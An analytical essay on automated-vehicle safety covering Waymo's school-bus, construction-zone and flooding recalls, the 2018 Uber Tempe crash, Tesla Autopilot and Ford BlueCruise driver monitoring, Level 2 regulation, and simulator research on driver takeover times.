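Unlike in the incidents behind the recall, the software was apparently uncertain enough to request help, and the car stood still while it waited. The error came from the agent's answer, a single word that was enough to release the car. A more cautious design would treat the answer as one piece of evidence and keep the car waiting as long as its own cameras showed red lights. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It combines two questions, and an agent who could see the bus but not its lights would have had to answer "No".

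The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also still unclear how many other incidents involved remote staff. NHTSA asked Waymo for video of any remote assistance in each one, and for the criteria by which the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed. (Whether enough agents are free when many cars ask at once is a separate problem, which San Francisco's blackout exposed in December 2025.)

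### Why a second channel may agree

Whether the monitor in Kopetz's design would have stopped a car from passing a school bus depends on what it checks. The path past the bus was usually clear, and Waymo recorded no collisions from this behaviour, so a monitor that checks only for collisions would probably have approved most of these paths. A monitor that also applied the school-bus rule, but used the same predictions and ranking as the primary system, would have made the same mistake.

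A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let p be the share of encounters in which the primary system wrongly plans to go, and let q be the share of those mistakes that the monitor lets through. The car then passes the bus illegally in

p × q

of its encounters. Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000 and that the monitor, when it judges independently, misses 1 mistake in 100.

| Illustrative case | q | Illegal passes |
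| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor judges independently | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| Half of the primary's mistakes come from something the monitor shares | 0.505 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All of them do | 1 | 1 in 1,000, as with no monitor |

A common-cause share of 5% was enough to spoil the benefit of spare hardware. The share could be much larger for errors of judgement, because engineers tend to write all the channels from one specification and train them on recordings from one fleet. Separate chips and power supplies do not prevent these shared errors.

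A monitor that used different criteria would help. It might hold the car for as long as it detects an extended stop arm, without using predictions. Engineers could verify that rule easily, although they would still have to show that the monitor detects the arm. But if a bus broke down with its arm out, the car would wait until somebody intervened, often a remote agent like the one in Michigan.

### Closed lanes and a flooded road

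In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records two groups of incidents. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into active construction. Waymo says the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

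As with the school buses, the company dealt with one way of making the mistake, and its cars then made it in another. But the school-bus defect arrived with a single software release, while the construction-zone recall covers vehicles produced since March 2022, so that weakness was probably an old one that freeway service exposed. Seven cars in one region went wrong on the same day, as one would expect when every car has the same software.

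Engineers need to know which kind of error they are dealing with, because the remedies differ.

| Kind of error | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An unrecognised object | Cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs | Better recognition, or advance information about planned closures |
| A misread rule | Cars moved off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle while a school bus was loading | A different ranking of the rules |
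| An unnoticed exit from the ODD | A car that has missed the signs drives on at normal speed in closed lanes | A check for signs that the car is somewhere it was not designed to drive |

The last row assumes that closed lanes are outside the ODD, which the recall report does not state. It also shows how one error can lead to another, because a car that fails to recognise a sign has no basis for detecting that it has left its ODD. A check that relied on the same recognition software would fail too.

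Waymo's remedy for the construction zones covers all three. It improves recognition, changes the priorities and makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, so the car no longer has to be sure before it reduces the risk. Waymo also improved its information about planned works and enabled more remote assistance for cars that do enter a zone. It began updating vehicles on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and completed the update on 29 June.

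In a third case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and still drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, which Waymo applied the same day. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which a car is more likely to meet a flooded fast road. Narrowing the ODD in this way is quick and needs no new driving software, but it depends on accurate forecasts and maps. The permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May.

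### How developers search for such errors

Because these errors raise no alarm in the car, developers have to look for them in other ways, usually starting with a list of scenarios. For a stopped school bus, the list might cover the road layout, the car's direction of approach, the make of bus, the state of its lights, the position of the stop arm, the daylight, the children and the behaviour of other drivers. With five options for each of these eight factors, there are 390,625 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of options and catch many defects. But the 2025 defect occurred only when at least three conditions coincided: a bus was still loading, the system predicted that the driver of the bus or of another priority vehicle intended to move, and the car was apparently in the way. Pairwise tests can miss such a combination. Coverage measures also leave out any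 factor that is missing from the list.

Simulation lets engineers test many more combinations. They can replay a recorded encounter and keep the stop arm out for ten seconds longer. They can also simulate rare events more often than they occur in traffic and correct for the difference afterwards. If a dangerous situation occurs in 1 of 10,000 real encounters, they might simulate it in 1 of 10 and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. If the car fails in 5% of those situations, the estimate for real traffic is 5 failures per million encounters. The estimate depends on knowing how common the situation is, and it leaves out failures in situations missing from the simulator.

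Bad weather and lost sensors are convenient to test because engineers can add artificial fog or blank out a camera in old recordings without changing the correct answer. Su and colleagues' sensor-fault simulations were tests of this kind, which show whether the software still recognises what is there. The car on the flooded road would have passed such a test, since it detected the water.

Uncertainty estimates address a different weakness. A classifier's confidence is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90%. The car must then decide how much doubt to tolerate. Let p be the probability that a bus is still loading, and suppose that wrongly passing it is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly waiting. Waiting is the better choice whenever

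1,000 × p > 1 − p,

that is, whenever p is above about 0.1%. A car that is 99% sure that the bus has finished should therefore keep waiting. Classifiers are hard to calibrate at such extremes, because the test data contain few examples. And an estimate of this kind concerns what the software sees. It gives no warning that two rules are in the wrong order.

Developers can also train a detector for unfamiliar inputs, which compares each scene with those in the training data. It might flag an unusual arrangement of cones, but not an ordinary yellow bus, because buses are familiar from that data. False alarms also limit its use. At two million miles a week, one false alarm per 1,000 miles would cause the fleet 2,000 needless slowdowns or calls to an agent every week.

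After every update, developers rerun stored scenarios to check that nothing has got worse. These regression tests are the natural way to catch a change like the one of August 2025, but they can do so only if the stored scenarios include buses that stay stopped for a long time, and if a test counts setting off early as a failure even when the car hits nothing.

Waymo and the Austin district also ran tests with real buses. Together they recorded different light patterns and conditions, according to a Waymo statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In early December 2025 the district offered a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars, School Transportation News reports. Such a test can show whether the software handles different lamps and stop arms. It shows much less about situations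 like the one on East Oltorf Street a few weeks later, where drivers were passing the bus on both sides and an agent in another state made the final decision.

It also can't establish that violations have become rare. After n encounters without a violation, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Sixty parking-lot runs without a violation would therefore show only that the rate is below about 1 in 20. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that met 500 stopped school buses a day would need 600 school days, or more than three school years, to reach that number, and Waymo couldn't change the relevant software during that time.

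## Tempe, March 2018: a supervisor who was not watching

When software can't detect its own errors, a developer can put a person behind the wheel to catch them. Uber was testing cars this way in Tempe, Arizona, when one killed a pedestrian on 18 March 2018. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS, apparently intended for Level 4. The trained, paid operator in the driver's seat kept looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

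### The last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m., on a dry road with street lights, the car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, far from any crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's logs and video of the operator.

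| Seconds before impact | What the software made of the woman | What the car and the operator did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car drives on |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | The car drives on |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still | The car drives on |
| 3.9 | A vehicle moving along the next lane | The car drives on |
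| 3.8 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | The car drives on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | The car drives on |
| 2.5 | A bicycle moving along the next lane | The car drives on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around is no longer possible; the software holds back the brakes for one second |
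| About 1 | Unchanged | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Unchanged | An alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died at the scene.

The software detected her early enough but could not predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It then assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay put. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of them on a collision course until the end. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times,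 and Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The delay applied when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, though she received no alert that she needed to. If the hazard remained, the car braked hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alert.

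Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms. That was a reasonable worry, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car (not necessarily because it had braked needlessly). But the limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the full braking that police measured on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop. Under Uber's limits, braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the brakes would have come on so slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the figure is about 23 mph. (These are rough calculations that ignore any lag in the brakes.)

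The Volvo also had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's installation disabled whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated speed range for pedestrians ended at 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed. But a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

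### The operator and the company

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with the woman in plain view, and the NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This estimate is conservative because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. But the operator had spent 34% of the car's moving time looking down at the centre console. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a time on the same stretch of road one lap earlier, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its log has no record of any interaction then.

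The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing the road while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

Uber banned phones in its test cars and had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times and received a performance reward.

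Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver so that it could run more cars, and it hardly checked on the drivers, who now worked alone. It had already switched off one automatic safeguard and restricted another on the assumption that a person would step in.

### Three things a supervisor has to do

The argument for a human supervisor is that an imperfect system is safe enough if someone is there to correct it. This holds only if the person is watching, notices the error in time and does the right thing. Let w, n and a be the chances of each, given the ones before. The supervisor then catches

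w × n × a

of the errors. With 90% for each, that comes to 73%, so more than a quarter of the errors still get through.

Research on monitoring is discouraging about w. The NTSB cites evidence of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works, from simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare. An improvement in the software can therefore be cancelled out by worse supervision. Suppose a system errs once in 100 miles and its supervisor misses 1 error in 100, which leaves one uncorrected error every 10,000 miles. If the system improves to one error in 1,000 miles and the supervisor now misses 1 in 10, the result is exactly the same. (The numbers are invented, and complacency need not grow that fast.)

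It is hard even for a watchful supervisor to notice in time that the car isn't responding, because it might still be about to brake. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. At 45 mph, a car that brakes firmly but comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, has to start about 3.3 seconds before it would reach an obstacle, while an emergency stop has to start about 1.1 seconds before. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has a little over two seconds to realise that it won't, decide to intervene and press the brake pedal.

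The Tempe operator could take over when warned. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But her job was to catch errors that came without warning. Takeover experiments examine a different situation, in which drivers may look away until the system warns them that it is disengaging.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the 2023 recall

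Level 2 cars sold to the public also rely on a human to supervise them, although they are not automated driving systems. Their drivers don't get the three weeks of training that Uber gave its operators, and they have no employer who could check the video. Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed, is the best-documented case.

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) covers 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing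 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, for more than ten seconds in 19, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

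In 55 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, usually by turning the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later.

These figures can't show how often supervision works, because crash files leave out the errors that drivers caught. The figures don't give a reliable crash rate either. Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The analysis does establish that Tesla's attention checks were too weak, because drivers who satisfied them still crashed with hazards in full view.

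Compared with other Level 2 systems, Autopilot had weak checks on its use and a design that encouraged drivers to trust it. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted, and it switched its steering off if the driver persisted. The other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA described this as a mismatch between weak usage controls and high control authority.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the software remedy added checks away from controlled-access highways and eventually suspended the steering feature for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes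 in cars that already had the remedy, and notes that one part of it was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. NHTSA had also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The agency does not appear to have announced whether the update works.

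Attention has moved to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is also Level 2 despite its name. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.9 million cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated an older investigation into whether the system detects poor visibility and warns the driver. That investigation covered 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

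Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi that cites 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. Forty-three videos from a fleet of millions don't show how common this is, and some could be staged. But if even a few are genuine, a driver can fall asleep without the car promptly stopping. In June 2026, a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. It isn't yet clear what the driver was doing. NHTSA is investigating the crash, and The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations of this kind since 2016.

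### What a camera can and can't check

A camera that follows the driver's eyes improves on sensing hands, but it did not prevent two fatal crashes in early 2024. Both cars were using Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that has such a camera and allows hands-free driving on certain highways. They hit stationary vehicles at 75 mph in San Antonio and 72 mph in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

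Ford's monitor defines distraction as looking away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could repeatedly look down for 4.5 seconds and up for half a second, spending 90% of the trip looking away without an alert. The San Antonio driver, who was probably looking at the navigation screen, repeatedly glanced away from the road and looked back only very briefly in between.

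NTSB investigators also put a stand-in driver in front of the same type of camera, had the driver look at set points and hold a phone upright, and noted how the system classified each gaze. This demonstration used one driver and gives no error rate, but it showed that the monitor could classify looking at a phone in the line of sight as looking at the road. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, which the monitor was not designed to detect.

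BlueCruise has a second mode in which the driver must hold the wheel. If the car detects no force on the wheel, it gives the first reminder after 15 seconds. At 70 mph, it travels nearly half a kilometre in that time.

An alert that sounds after five seconds of looking away from the road would not have helped during the Tempe operator's last glance. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up five seconds later, just as the alert would have sounded. But it would also have sounded during a 26.5-second glance a lap earlier and a 6.9-second glance in the final three minutes. If a supervisor had also received those alerts, Uber might have stopped her from driving long before the crash. Such monitoring works mainly by changing drivers' habits, and much less by alerting them in the last second before a crash.

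### When supervision is worth having

There is a good case for keeping a human supervisor, especially in prototypes. A person shares none of the software's code or training data, and so is less likely than a second computer channel to make the same mistake. If Uber's operator had been watching, they would probably have recognized a woman with a bicycle, whom the software classified as a succession of different objects.

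Employers can also monitor the operators who supervise automated cars. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed action suppression, and kept the cars to a one-mile loop at 25 mph or less. The NTSB said that the changes to staffing and monitoring began to address the problem. That cautious wording is fair, since there was no evidence yet of how well the changes worked.

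Private drivers have no such employer. A camera can detect where they are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road, and a very good Level 2 system gives them little reason to. A more serious objection is that designers leave things out once they can count on a driver. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that it has never detected moving, so that it doesn't brake for signs and bridges. Ford doesn't mention this in the owner's manual. It also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking to react reliably in conditions like those of the two crashes. Ford's designers, like Uber's, left the driver to deal with obstacles that the sensors could not confirm.

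False braking on a highway is also dangerous, so Ford had a good reason for its choice. But a system with that limitation needs a more attentive driver, and BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Supervision makes sense as an addition to the best automatic braking available, but it is a poor reason to leave that braking out.

### Rules for Level 2 monitoring

The US has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require one, and that Ford detect accumulated short glances and phones held in the line of sight. Ford pointed out that one of the drivers had been drunk and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to David Shepardson of Reuters.

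Many other countries, including those of the EU, apply vehicle rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2, and came into force in September 2024. A car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver seems disengaged, it must give distinct warnings, and if the driver still doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a complete stop. (Level 3 cars have separate rules.)

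This limits how long a car can drive with nobody supervising it, so a sleeping driver should not get far. It helps less when a driver looks down at the wrong moment, because the whole sequence in Tempe took under six seconds. UNECE concedes that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Under the regulation, manufacturers should also not advertise with terms that national authorities have found misleading.

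AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems takes effect in China on 1 January 2027. The standard applies to features that stay in one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route, and its requirements include data recording and user training. The training requirement goes further than the UN regulation, which requires manufacturers to supply educational material but states that it can't guarantee drivers will read or understand it.

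## Takeover experiments: how quickly and how well drivers resume control

At Level 3, drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the car issues a transition demand. Researchers have tested how well drivers do this in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all of them in driving simulators. On average, drivers first steer or brake about three seconds after the demand, but some take much longer. Response time also does not measure how well drivers control the car afterwards.

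### A typical experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a fairly standard setup at Delft University of Technology. Participants learned what the automated system could and couldn't do, practised for ten minutes, and then sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 100 km/h while they did an n-back task, a memory test that involves comparing each new item with one from a few steps earlier. The transition demand came at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began. Each participant took over nine times, in three traffic densities and with three secondary tasks.

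The car often demands a takeover because of an obstacle, such as two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. The lead time, or time budget, is the time from the demand until the car would reach the obstacle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that seven seconds was a common choice. At 100 km/h, the car covers 194 metres in that time.

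The takeover time usually ends when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. To judge the quality of a takeover, researchers record how hard the driver brakes and swerves, how far the car strays in its lane, and whether it crashes. They also commonly record the smallest time to collision, where time to collision is the time left before impact if nobody changed speed.

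### From looking up to understanding the scene

After the demand, drivers have to look up, put down whatever they are holding, move their hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening and then bring the car onto a safe path. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, set out to measure when drivers regain both physical and mental control. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator. UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a summary by the German insurers' accident researchers, gives the times by which 90% of drivers had completed each step after a very distracting drive:

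| Step | Time after the demand |
| --- | --- |
| First look at the road | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7 to 8 seconds |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12 to 15 seconds |

The researchers treated glances at the mirror and speedometer as signs that drivers were taking in the traffic situation. Drivers resuming control made these glances up to five seconds later than people who had been driving manually. Many must therefore have steered for several seconds before they knew what was behind them or how fast they were going.

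The first touch of the wheel is therefore a poor measure of safe control. Liang and colleagues report that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between scenarios, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. Some experiments still use a similar measure. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, which used a five-second lead time, measured reaction time up to the moment the driver pressed a "takeover" button.

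Being aware of their surroundings may not be enough for drivers to take over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) discusses several experiments in which drivers who were more aware did not take over any better. Spare mental capacity seemed to matter more. For example, a driver can see that the lane is blocked and still be too overloaded to brake smoothly while checking the next lane.

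### The 2019 baseline

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

Many of the experiments had compared two conditions directly, which allowed Zhang and colleagues to estimate what makes drivers faster or slower.

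| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| A handheld device instead of none | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| The second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
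| An audible demand instead of a purely visual one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |

A statistical model of all 520 conditions also found that handheld devices delay takeover, but by only 0.56 seconds in an urgent situation, less than half the phone delay in the table. Much of the delay seems to come from moving the arms, so Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent and suggest a mounted display instead.

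Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time. They may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so a slow takeover does not necessarily mean the driver couldn't have been faster. The highest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, apparently came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age, even though some of the experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. They suggest that older drivers compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious. Sekadakis, in *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, instead estimates that mean takeover time rises by 0.034 seconds per year of age, or about 1.4 seconds over 40 years. That estimate comes from comparing different studies, and those with older participants tend to differ in other ways,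 such as using better simulators. Comparisons within one experiment avoid this problem, so the finding of no clear effect seems more trustworthy, at least up to about age 70.

### Newer studies and the quality of takeovers

A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, associates urgent demands with 36.7% longer takeover times. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite. Urgent demands and short time budgets usually occur together, so a regression that includes both may not be able to separate their effects. The older result is easier to believe because direct comparisons of long and short budgets support it.

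The newer meta-analysis, which is more informative about takeover quality, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. A short takeover time is therefore no evidence of a safe takeover. The association doesn't prove that haste causes crashes, since people may react fastest in the most dangerous scenarios.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 drivers at two simulators, with eight trials each. The car drove itself at 68 mph towards roadworks or at 37 mph in congestion. Participants watched a film on a mounted phone, played Tetris on a handheld one, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. After two to four minutes, the car issued a takeover demand, and they had 30 seconds to take over.

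Phone users often took over quickly because they carried on with the film or game while driving. Magazine readers were more likely to put the magazine down. Some participants took longer than the ten seconds that UN rules allow a Level 3 driver to respond. Even putting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay. Eye-tracking showed that drivers hardly ever checked their mirrors.

These findings may partly reflect the instructions, which were to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". Nobody told participants to put the phone away. The two sites also measured takeover differently. At University College London, participants took over by using the wheel or pedals, while at Loughborough they said "Ready to drive" and a researcher then gave them control.

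Sekadakis tested whether an interface that combined sounds, vibrations and visual displays, and adapted them to the driver, could improve takeovers. Participants noticed the request to take over sooner and had fewer close encounters with other vehicles, but they took longer to complete the takeover. Measuring takeover time alone would therefore have missed the interface's benefits.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) has the largest recent dataset, with 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. It analyses the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept to the lane or followed another vehicle. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, so the time at which the system switches off is a poor marker of when a takeover starts.

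In 2,031 cases the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road and had usually chosen to intervene, so a Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a film would probably need longer to stop the gap from closing.

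### The slow tail

Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) criticises the habit of designing takeovers around the mean or median driver. They had 26 people read a newspaper or monitor the system, then asked them to take over although nothing was wrong. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car that allowed only the average time would have given many of them long enough to take over, but not the slowest, who needed far more.

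The standard deviation in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, 1.45 seconds, measures how much the average takeover times of different experiments vary. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do, so the figure can't show how many drivers are slow. The German simulator study is more useful because it shows how long the slowest tenth took. If 90% of drivers had switched off the automation after about 7.5 seconds, a lead time of 7.5 seconds leaves one driver in ten not yet driving when the car reaches the obstacle.

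Estimating the share for other lead times requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, so a reasonable choice is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The share of drivers not ready after t seconds is then

1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median time and σ measures the spread. The experiment with the 60-second countdown had a mean of 19.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds, which gives a σ of about 0.45. Applying that spread to the German drivers, with 90% ready at 7.5 seconds, gives a median of 4.2 seconds and a mean of 4.7 seconds.

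| Lead time | Drivers not ready | Not ready if 1 in 100 can't respond at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 35% | 36% |
| 7.5 seconds | 10% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 15 seconds | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 30 seconds | Less than 0.001% | 1.0% |

With a lead time equal to the mean, 41% of drivers would not be ready. At 10 seconds the share looks small, but if a fleet issued 10,000 demands a day, about 270 would still go unanswered in time. (The calculation assumes that drivers hurry equally whatever the lead time. In fact they take longer when they have longer, so the real shares at 15 and 30 seconds are probably higher.)

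Once drivers are ready, they also need time to avoid the obstacle. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that compared buffers of three to six seconds between the takeover and the obstacle. Drivers needed at least four seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. A 10-second lead time then leaves six seconds for the takeover itself. On the same assumptions, about 22% of drivers would take longer than that.

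Earlier warning would give drivers more time to take over, but Liang and colleagues conclude that it can come too early, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. Across the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. One study found a budget of 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. The predictions would have to be especially good for drivers who are slow to take over, but experiments provide the fewest examples of these drivers.

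### Drivers who are asleep or ill

The right-hand column of the table stops improving at 1% because extra seconds don't help a driver who can't respond. The 1% is invented, but drivers do fall asleep. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) notes that long, uneventful automated driving makes people sleepy. Its protocol therefore used 20 minutes of monotonous driving, compared with a minute or less in the Delft experiment.

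In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people sleep in a simulator for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes. Participants arrived in the evening, having slept about four hours the night before. The car then raised the backrest, sounded a warning and gave them 30 seconds to take over. People who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors than people who were already awake. Their heart rates rose, but their brain activity still showed signs of sleep, so a driver can look alert while thinking slowly.

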